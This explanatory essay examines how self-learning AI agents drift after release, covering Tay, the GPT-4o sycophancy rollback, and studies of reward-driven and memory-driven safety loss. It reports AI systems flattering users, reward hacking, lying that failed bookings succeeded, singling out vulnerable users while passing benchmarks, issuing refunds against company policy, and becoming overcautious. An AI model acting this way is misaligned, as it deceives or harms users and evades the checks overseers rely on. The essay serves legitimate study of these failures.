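# Robustness of self-learning AI agents and the case for standards that cover the whole lifecycle

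## What robustness means for an AI agent that keeps learning

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps to reach a goal. A program that reads a bug report, searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again when they fail is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not. Most agents today have at their core a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text, and other software around the model lets it search the web, run code or send messages. Developers normally test an agent before they release it, but some agents keep changing afterwards. They save notes on past tasks, write new programs for their own use, or retrain on users' ratings. Their behaviour can therefore get better or worse without an engineer changing the code.

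Since 2019, a number of researchers and public bodies have argued that standards for AI should cover a system's whole lifecycle, from conception through design, testing, release, operation and change to retirement. To judge that argument, readers need to know fairly precisely what changes in an agent and how much they can learn from a test before release about its behaviour six months later.

### Agents, robustness and learning in use

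*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety and security of these systems, describes an agent's work as a loop of five stages: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. The agent takes in observations, makes a plan, carries it out by calling tools, compares the outcome with the goal, and updates what it will use next time. Because each step builds on the one before, a small error early in a task can lead to a seriously wrong action later. Some agents lack the fifth stage or lose its results when the task ends. A self-learning agent, which many researchers call "self-evolving", keeps those results, so what it encounters in use changes how it behaves afterwards.

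Robustness is how far a system keeps a stated property when conditions change. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, defines it similarly in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* as "the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions". A claim of robustness should specify both the property and the change in conditions. Over a thousand tasks, an agent can stay accurate at writing code but lose its habit of refusing to write malicious code. The agent is then robust only in its coding accuracy, and simply calling it "robust" would hide the loss.

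Engineers have traditionally studied robustness by keeping the system fixed and varying its inputs, for instance with blurred photographs, misspelt requests or inputs crafted by an attacker. A self-learning agent does not stay fixed, because its inputs also change it. Engineers use the term "drift" for changes over time in either the data a system receives or the system's behaviour. In a self-learning agent, both can change at once, and the change in data may cause the change in behaviour.

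### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts that can change in use.

The language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and retraining changes them. Memory is stored text from past tasks, which the agent retrieves and reads before it acts. Tools are programs that the agent can call. Some agents write new tools, save them for later tasks, or adopt code from public websites. The workflow is the fixed order of steps and model calls that the agent uses to handle a task. It may change, for example, from requesting one answer from the model to requesting three and picking one.

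An agent can learn while its weights stay the same, because a model's output depends on both its weights and the text it is given. Adding a paragraph of notes from last week's tasks to that text changes the output. The effect can be large. Shao and colleagues found that one coding agent's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that it declines, fell from 99.4% to 54.4% once the model was given notes from earlier tasks. New tools and a new workflow work in a comparable way, since they change what happens before and after each call to the model.

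A developer who truthfully says that "the model has not changed since release" has therefore ruled out only one of four routes by which the agent could have changed. The name and version of the backbone model (the language model the agent is built on) are not enough to identify the agent people are using.

### The update rule

Shao and colleagues put the whole process into one line:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

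In words, the new components are a function of the old components, the trajectory and the feedback.

- θ (theta) stands for all four components together: model, memory, tools and workflow. In much of machine learning the same letter means the weights alone, so the wider meaning is worth keeping in mind.
- τ (tau) is the trajectory, the record of one task. It runs s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to s_k, where each s is a situation that the agent faces and each a is the action that it takes there.
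- r is the feedback signal, the rating, reward or outcome from which the system learns. It can come from outside, as with a customer's rating, or from the agent's own check of its work.
- f is the "evolution function", the procedure that turns experience into change. It may retrain the weights, write a note into memory, save a tool or rearrange the workflow, or do several of these together.
- θ′ is the agent that begins the next task.

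Suppose a travel agent of this kind books a 7.40 train and the customer gives five stars. The trajectory is the search, the choice and the payment, and the feedback is the five stars. From these, f might write the note "customers like early trains". The agent will have read this note when it serves the next customer.

The same rule applies after every task, so θ₁ = f(θ₀, τ₀, r₀) and θ₂ = f(θ₁, τ₁, r₁). Repeated substitution shows that the agent after a thousand tasks depends on the released version θ₀, the procedure f, and every trajectory and piece of feedback in between. Their order can matter too, because a misleading note in the first week affects how the agent acts in the second, and therefore the experience it learns from in the third.

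Formally, designers look for the f that maximizes the sum of u(τ, r) over all tasks, where u measures usefulness, typically how well the agent performs. The sum includes no other property, so if refusing harmful requests does not raise u, nothing in the procedure protects the refusals. They may survive or disappear as a side effect of the search for better performance. A designer can add a term for safety, but has to think of it and find a way to measure it.

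Nobody can write out f for a large neural network and solve it. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of an agent with the same customers may still come to behave differently. An engineer can use the formula to identify what an agent's later behaviour depends on, but has to run experiments to find out how much that behaviour will change.

### When other agents are present

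The rule so far describes one agent and its surroundings. Often the surroundings include other agents, whose actions also affect the trajectory. For example, a program that negotiates prices receives offers from other programs, so those programs partly determine what it records that day.

Qi and colleagues explain that the standard model of a single agent is a Markov decision process, in which the chance of the next situation depends on the present situation and the agent's action. With several agents, the appropriate model is a Markov game, in which the next situation depends on all the agents' actions and each agent has its own reward.

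If the other agents are learning too, each has its own θ, its own f and its own feedback. Agent A may then take the same action on Monday and Tuesday and get different responses, because agent B learned something overnight, possibly from A. Testing A alone leaves out B's influence, and even a test that includes B covers only B's current behaviour, which may change by next month. The response of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, HAI (2020), to a European Commission consultation on AI has a separate section on testing and operating AI in multi-system environments, under the heading of unknown risks.

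An agent's robustness at any time after release therefore depends on its design (the released version θ₀ and the update procedure f), the inputs it has received since release, and the other agents around it. A test on release day examines only the design, and most such tests examine θ₀ but not f.

### An invented example: one spam filter, three histories

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A spam filter takes one step per message and hardly counts as an agent, but the update rule also applies to it.

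The filter keeps a tally of users' reports for each phrase in a set. When a user reports a message as "spam" or "not spam", the filter adds the report to the tally for the phrase in that message. It blocks messages containing a phrase if most reports on that phrase are "spam", and delivers them if it has no reports on the phrase. Here θ is the tallies, r is the users' reports, and f is the step that adds the reports to the tallies.

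Before release, the developer tests the filter on 1,000 messages. Thirty belong to a recent parcel-fee scam, for which the filter has no tally yet. A hundred are newsletters, 95 genuine and 5 spam. Another hundred announce prizes, 5 genuine and 95 spam. The filter sorts the other 770 correctly, both in this test and later. It delivers all the parcel scam messages and newsletters and blocks all the prize announcements, which makes 30 + 5 + 5 = 40 errors, or 4%.

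Three companies now install identical copies. At the first, staff report spam carefully. At the second, staff do the same but also click "spam" on newsletters instead of unsubscribing. At the third, a spammer gains control of enough accounts to outvote everyone else and marks prize and parcel messages as "not spam". Six months later, the developer runs the original 1,000 messages through each copy.

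| Copy | Parcel scam | Newsletters | Prizes | Errors in 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On release | delivered | delivered | blocked | 30 + 5 + 5 = 40 | 4% |
| Careful staff | blocked | delivered | blocked | 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 | 1% |
| Staff who report newsletters | blocked | blocked | blocked | 0 + 95 + 5 = 100 | 10% |
| Spammer with many accounts | delivered | delivered | delivered | 30 + 5 + 95 = 130 | 13% |

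The code is the same in every row, but even the kind of failure depends on the history. All 100 errors at the second company are genuine messages that nobody received, and all 130 at the third are spam that got through. Design still matters a good deal. The third copy would also have ended at 1% if the developer had written f to ignore reports from the spammer's accounts and the third company's honest staff had been as careful as those at the first.

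The test before release was a snapshot test, a test of one version of a system at one moment. Its result, 40 errors on these 1,000 messages, is still correct for that version, but the test could not show which of the lower rows a given customer would end up in.

A developer can do better than that before release, though. Both bad histories are easy to imagine, and a tester could have found the 10% and the 13% in an afternoon by feeding the filter a few thousand fake reports. The developer could also have restricted f by locking the decisions on newsletters and prizes, so that only the parcel decision could change. The errors on this test set would then lie between 10 and 40 whatever anyone reported, and the 4% would become a maximum. But a locked filter cannot respond when fraudsters start to write newsletters. Stopping all learning at release is even more limiting, because spam keeps changing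 and the frozen filter would go on delivering the parcel scam indefinitely. Learning after release can help as well as harm in this example, since the best of the four rows is a copy that learned.

### The lifecycle, and where the claim comes from

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which governments adopted in May of that year, now divides the lifecycle of an AI system into seven phases:

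1. plan and design
2. collect and process data
3. build models, or adapt existing ones to a task
4. test, evaluate, verify and validate
5. make available for use
6. operate and monitor
7. retire

The phases often repeat and need not come in this order. An earlier version, which JD Supra's *AI Watch* reproduces, had four phases and treated retirement as a decision that could be made at any point during operation. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle. In the update rule, the first three phases produce θ₀ and f, the fourth tests θ₀, and the sixth supplies the trajectories and the feedback. For a self-learning agent, the second and third phases continue during the sixth, because the agent collects data and adapts itself while people are using it. The OECD revised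 its definition of an AI system in 2023 partly to reflect that some systems continue to evolve after deployment.

One principle in the Recommendation is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". Another is that those who build or run AI should manage risks in each phase on an ongoing basis. Neither principle is legally binding or specifies what engineers should measure or how often.

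Two weeks after the OECD adopted its text, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), together with some researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, made a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which coordinates American work on technical standards. They quoted the OECD's principle and asked NIST to consider standards for the process of development, "not simply when a product ships to market". In context, the phrase refers mainly to research and development, though people sometimes cite it as a call for checks after release. The submission also proposed a checklist on which researchers would record what a system is meant to do, what they did to make it robust and how they would gain assurance of this, all before putting the system into practice. It is good evidence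 that some problems need to be checked for before a product is sold, but it offers less support for checking for problems that arise afterwards.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. The Commission observed that software updates and machine learning can change how a product works after it is sold and so create new risks. It wrote that existing law "predominantly focuses on safety risks present at the time of placing on the market". It suggested requiring high-risk systems to be robust and accurate in all phases of the lifecycle. It also wanted a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it, and added that systems that learn from experience may need repeated assessments.

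The European Commission qualified the point in its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a companion to the White Paper published the same day. According to the report, producers already had to consider a product's use over its whole lifetime when they assessed its risks, and had to alert the authorities and act if they learned of a danger later. Railway law already had a procedure for vehicles modified after certification. The gap was therefore narrower than the White Paper's sentence suggests, and concerned products whose later behaviour the producer could not fully work out in advance. According to a footnote, such products were still rare, because "self-learning" mostly referred to learning during training. Machines in healthcare, for example, normally stopped learning once their training was over. That objection was fair in 2020, but it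 carries less weight for agents that write to their own memory after each task, like those Shao and colleagues examined five years later.

### A version of the claim that could turn out false

The claim that standards must cover the whole lifecycle is hard to disagree with, but also hard to test as stated. One way to make it more precise is to start with actual failures and determine which ones a check before release would have missed.

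Some failures are already present in the released version, and a competent snapshot test would find them. If most failures of learning agents are like this, better testing before release is enough and the case for lifecycle standards is weak. Other failures are absent on release day but would appear if testers ran the update procedure through a range of plausible histories, as with the newsletters and the spammer above. These failures are a reason for a different test before release, one that examines f as well as θ₀, but they do not by themselves show that anyone needs to look again later. Full support for the case for lifecycle standards comes only from failures that depend on inputs or other agents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or reproduced beforehand. The last two groups are hard to separate because almost any history looks foreseeable once it has happened, so it is fairer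 to ask what a well-funded tester would have tried at the time.

Later checks also have to come soon enough to matter, a condition that supporters of lifecycle standards tend to overlook. If an agent goes wrong within an hour and does its damage by the evening, a yearly or even monthly reassessment would only document the event. The useful rule would limit what the agent may learn without a person's approval.

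## Chatbots that learned from their users' messages and ratings

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to chat in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, and took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered people. The two chatbots learned from their users in different ways, and it is unclear how much Tay learned at all.

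### Tay in 2016

Tay's developers started it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. One of them told BuzzFeed on launch day that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets" (quoted in Walker, 2016). Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called the bot an experiment in real-time machine learning.

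After the shutdown, Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who it said had exploited a vulnerability. It did not describe the vulnerability, but an obvious candidate is Tay's response to "repeat after me", which was to repeat whatever the user typed next. The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post that quotes this search, concludes that users exploited a flaw in Tay and did not teach it anything.

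Walker thought the repeat function was only part of the problem, and Tay also produced some offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". When another asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. These replies do not prove that Tay learned from its users, because the public data it started with could have produced them from the start. To find out, an engineer would have to put the same questions to a copy saved at release and a copy saved 16 hours later, and no such comparison is public. Outsiders also do not know whether Microsoft built in the repeat function or Tay somehow acquired it.

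Tay is therefore weaker evidence about learning systems than its fame suggests. If most of the offensive posts came from the repeat function, a tester could have found the problem in minutes. If Tay instead learned to be offensive, the main lesson is that people had very little time to intervene.

### The slow loop behind ChatGPT

GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025, kept the same weights between releases. OpenAI collected data from users, trained a new version partly on that data, tested it, and then released it to everyone. Its staff ran the update rule f about every two months and could examine the result, θ′, before the public used it. A loop this slow gives people time to reject a new version. Some products now retrain on live use every few hours, which leaves far less time for that decision.

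OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model was trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and used fresher data.

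The result was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users regardless of merit. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not published how much weight it gave each signal.

An invented example shows how two harmless changes can do this. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply ranks higher when only the primary signal is used.

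- The developer adds user ratings at a weight of 0.4. The candid reply scores 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.00 and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so candour still wins.
- The developer instead leaves out the ratings and cuts the weight of the primary signal to 0.7. The scores are 0.56 and 0.42, and candour wins easily.
- The developer makes both changes. The scores are now 0.56 + 0.20 = 0.76 and 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.78, and training favours flattery.

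A team that tested each change separately would have approved both.

### What the tests showed, and why OpenAI released the update

In offline evaluations before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users.

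In A/B tests, a developer gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares the results. The users who tried the April update seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI tested several candidates this way and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

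Some expert testers, however, told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during this hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel about HH's sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if the channel was separate from the formal tests, but if the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had already identified the fault that OpenAI later said its tests had missed.

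OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and data from those same buttons had just helped train the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. ChatGPT told one user, who had proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" as a joke, that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

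OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, but restoring an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Without a controlled comparison, their count cannot show how many of these crises sycophancy caused or which version was responsible.

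OpenAI then committed to letting behavioural problems, including those involving personality and deception, block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release checks, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily in training. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, had a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to a note on the model's system card in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

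### The same loop at Meta, with numbers

OpenAI did not publish enough detail for outsiders to measure the effect of the ratings. Meta published more about a similar system. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of Llama 3 partly on heart-shaped "Love" reactions from people using the Meta AI chatbot.

About one message in a thousand receives such a heart. The team assembled a million examples, of which 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get one. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, using three different weights for the heart score to produce three models. They then tested each model on at least a million prompts from real users.

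| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Employees at OpenAI described roughly the opposite fault in HH, which was too eager to keep the conversation going. Positive feedback can apparently lead a model either to end conversations too soon or to prolong them, depending on when people give it.

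Han and colleagues also found that safety and hearts were negatively correlated. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the heart score sometimes penalised valid ones. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety score to compensate. If u in the update rule had consisted of hearts alone, training would have tended to lower the refusal rate.

### Earlier work with simulated users

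Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a developer pushes this loop further. Partly for ethical reasons, the researchers replaced real users with another language model, which simulated the users and supplied the ratings.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it for safety, and put it in four kinds of conversation. Users discussed a personal problem, asked for help with a booking, sought advice about a risky act, or raised political questions. Each round of training had the same steps:

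1. The model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies.
2. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth and the worst-rated sixteenth of the conversations.
3. Training made replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely.
4. The new version went into the next round, until ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or use violence. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

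In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a personal problem. The researchers therefore repeated that setting with a mix of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval, and the rest gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with almost everyone else. It identified the gameable users from cues in their background notes, which in the main experiment suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the notes no longer described them as gullible.

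This makes the fault hard to find by ordinary sampling. If a model mistreats only 2% of users, its average failure rate can rise by at most two percentage points. A tester who samples 100 users at random has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on their models and often found no change. In the 2% condition, the difference from the original model disappeared.

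The attempted remedies were disappointing. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved benchmark scores. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking.

These results show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm without anyone intending it. They do not measure how often commercial chatbots manipulate people. The users were artificial, the models were small even at the time (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and the researchers called the advice setting unrealistic.

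### Flattery in newer models

Later studies find that sycophancy is common, though none of those below repeats the 2% experiment on a current commercial model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no statistically significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the models behind the study's main chatbot. Even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarize participants' choices.

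*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises research in which AI systems validated people's actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. It also cites an analysis that reported high rates of sycophantic messages in chat logs from psychologically harmed users. Because those logs came from people already known to have been harmed, they cannot show how common such harm is. Sycophancy may not require user ratings. An April 2026 paper in *Nature*, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), reports that training models to be warm can increase it.

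Tests for sycophancy have also improved. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes one in which a model answers a factual question and then faces four increasingly elaborate objections, the last with a citation. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. Another test uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and counts how often a model absolves someone the forum's members blamed. Anthropic now reports a sycophancy score for its own models on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, over roughly 4,000 automated investigations each.

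### Inputs, design or testing

User input is hard to blame in the GPT-4o case. Some of Tay's users were trying to do damage, but there is no sign that anyone tried to manipulate ChatGPT's ratings. People clicked thumbs-up on answers they liked, as OpenAI had invited them to do.

Design explains more than data does. In Meta's trial, all three versions used the same data, but the repetitive goodbyes appeared only in the version that gave the ratings the most weight. The developer's decision about how much the ratings should count therefore made much of the difference. OpenAI's explanation that the new signals weakened an older one is consistent with this. However, a design failure reaches the public only if it also gets through testing.

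A better test before release would very probably have caught the flattery, which was there on the first day and which users spotted over a weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so the method was not new. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have had such tests, but also asks what they would have shown. That is a fair question, since OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its expert testers. A sycophancy score would have helped only if somebody had decided beforehand what score would stop a launch. The easiest rule is to reject a version that scores much worse than the one before, but a series of small increases could pass that rule every time, and GG, the version before HH, was already too flattering.

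By the standard set out earlier, the GPT-4o update is mostly a case for better snapshot tests, but it is also evidence against testing only once. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and an assessment of that version could not have covered a reward signal added eleven months later. To catch the problem, a standard would have had to apply to each update.

This case gives weaker support for monitoring a system after release. Monitoring and complaints were a useful backstop, since they stopped the update after the tests had failed to. They may also be the only way to find harms that take weeks of conversation to develop, and OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the company could have prevented this failure on 23 April, because its slow loop left time between training the model and releasing it. An agent that saves a note after every task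 and reads it before the next has no such gap unless its developer adds one.

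## Agents that learn from a memory of past tasks

Some agents write notes on the tasks they finish and read the relevant notes before they start a new task. The language model's weights stay fixed, so f in the update rule changes only the memory.

Developers give agents a memory of past tasks because it can improve performance, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest two risks. Notes from harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests, and a small gain in performance can become a loss when the same tasks arrive in a different order.

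### How an agent stores and uses a lesson

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe a cycle that these agents share:

1. The agent finishes a task, which leaves a trajectory (the record of what it saw and did) and some feedback.
2. A language model condenses the two into a short lesson.
3. The agent adds the lesson to its memory.
4. When a new task arrives, a search program picks out the stored lessons closest to it in meaning.
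5. The model reads the new task together with those lessons, and acts.

They write the last step as y = π([x; M(x)]), where x is the new task, M is the whole memory, and M(x) is the few lessons the search picked out. The square brackets join the two texts into one. π is the language model with its weights fixed, and y is what it does. If the same task x arrives twice, the outcome can differ only because M(x) has changed or because the model chooses its words partly at random.

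The experiments below mostly use two published designs. Agent Workflow Memory stores short lists of steps that worked, such as which links to click to find a project's main contributors. ReasoningBank stores more general advice, drawn from failures as well as successes. A typical lesson is to locate an object before trying to use it. Either memory can be offline, meaning the developer fills it in advance and then freezes it, or online, meaning it keeps growing while the agent works.

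### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested whether lessons from harmless tasks affect how an agent responds to harmful ones. They built agents on seven backbone models and first gave each agent an offline memory. The web agents drew lessons from 812 ordinary tasks on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites that includes a shop and a forum. The household agents, which plan actions in a simulated home, drew lessons from 269 harmless chores.

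The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of those requests that the agents carried out. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, the part of Agent-SafetyBench that they used has 657 web cases, and SafeAgentBench supplied 269 dangerous household instructions. At each step, the agent read the three closest lessons. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, first without the memory and then with it.

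| Backbone model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
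| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these differences are small. Claude's rise on BrowserART, for example, was six requests out of 100, and two runs of the same agent could plausibly differ by that much. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single result. The average rise was about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 8 on SafeAgentBench and 3 on Agent-SafetyBench.

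With an online memory, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, an agent built on Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as continuing erosion. But an increase of about three points is modest, so the run is better evidence that the problem does not correct itself than that it keeps getting worse.

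### Why the lessons have this effect

One of the household tests asks the agent to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent had retrieved three lessons, on activating key components, finding and moving objects, and breaking a task into steps. It judged each one relevant and planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet. Nothing in the lessons is dangerous, but they all cover how to complete a task and not when to stop.

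The researchers hired three people to examine cases in which an agent behaved safely without the lessons and unsafely with them, and to assign each case one main cause. In some cases, a lesson recommended an action that is safe in most settings but was dangerous in that one, such as lighting something. In others, the lesson was a generic routine like "open, then place". For GPT-4o on BrowserART, these two causes accounted for 95% of the cases.

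The third cause is that the lessons helped the agent produce a properly formatted plan, which it had failed to do before. This explained 39% of Claude's cases in the household tests and between 18% and 33% of the other models'. In these cases the agent may have appeared safe at first only because it was incompetent, since an attack success rate does not distinguish an agent that declines from one that tries and fails. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in ability. The harm would be the same, but a developer who wants to restore the agent's caution needs to know how cautious it was to begin with.

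Another possible explanation is that the lessons make the input longer, and language models often do worse with longer inputs. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing the lessons and padding the agent's standing instructions with wordier versions of the same instructions until the total length matched. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with no memory, 51% with an online memory and 38% with the padding. Across the five models in this test, padding added between 0 and 3 percentage points on BrowserART, while the lessons added between 5 and 16, so length alone explains little of the increase. The test does not show which feature of the lessons matters, because the researchers did not try other comparisons, such as equally long notes on past tasks that contained no advice to act.

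Agents also behaved less safely when they retrieved more lessons at a time. This happened in web tasks with GPT-4o and in household tasks with Qwen3-14B, where agents that read seven or nine lessons did worse than those that read one or three. A developer could reduce the risk by having agents retrieve fewer lessons, though this would presumably make the memory less useful.

### When the memory also holds refusals

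An agent in real use will receive some harmful requests, and what it stores afterwards depends on how it responded. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks in with ordinary ones and manually set what the agent remembered about them. One version of the memory contained only refusals, another only cases where the agent had carried out the task, and a third both.

When agents remembered only cases where they had complied with harmful requests, attacks succeeded more often as learning went on. Memories of refusals largely prevented this increase, even when the agents also remembered complying. However, agents that remembered refusing also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started refusing some of those too. In the household tests, agents with both kinds of memory fell between the other two groups in both attack success rate and harmless tasks completed.

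In deployment, nobody sorts an agent's memories by hand. An agent that usually refuses requests will mostly store refusals and may become overcautious, while one that often complies will store examples of complying and retrieve them later. Agents with the same memory design could therefore become more cautious or more compliant, depending on the backbone model and the users.

### From one refund to a habit

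Shao and colleagues studied two more agents with memories. The first was the coding agent from the opening section, whose refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems, condensing its strategies into notes. The researchers then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code. Before learning, it refused 159 and carried out one. Afterwards, it refused 87 and carried out 33. In the remaining 40, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. The share of requests that produced working malware therefore rose by 20 percentage points, less than half the 45-point fall in refusals.

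The second agent, which handled customer service, learned to please customers at the company's expense, even though nobody had asked it for anything harmful.

The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversation between customers and an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, and every ten rounds they put ten test questions to it. Its behaviour was stable up to round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. The logs showed that in between, the agent had granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. An invented version of the same sequence, with an agent that reads the three closest records before it replies, shows how a single case can spread:

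- In round 54, a customer demands his money back for a blender that he dropped. Company policy excludes this, but the agent pays, and he gives five stars. The agent stores the conversation, the refund and the rating.
- In round 55, another customer complains that her kettle arrived a day late. The search returns the blender and two older complaints, in which the agent apologised and received three and four stars. The refund has the best rating, so the agent offers one and gets five stars again.
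- By round 58, two of the three closest records are refunds with five stars. A customer asks how to clean his coffee machine, and the agent offers him a refund.

The agent correctly infers that customers like refunds. But the ratings come only from customers, and no record contains the cost to the company. Once the agent refunds everyone, it also stops producing records of what happens when it solves the problem another way, so it never collects the evidence that might correct the habit.

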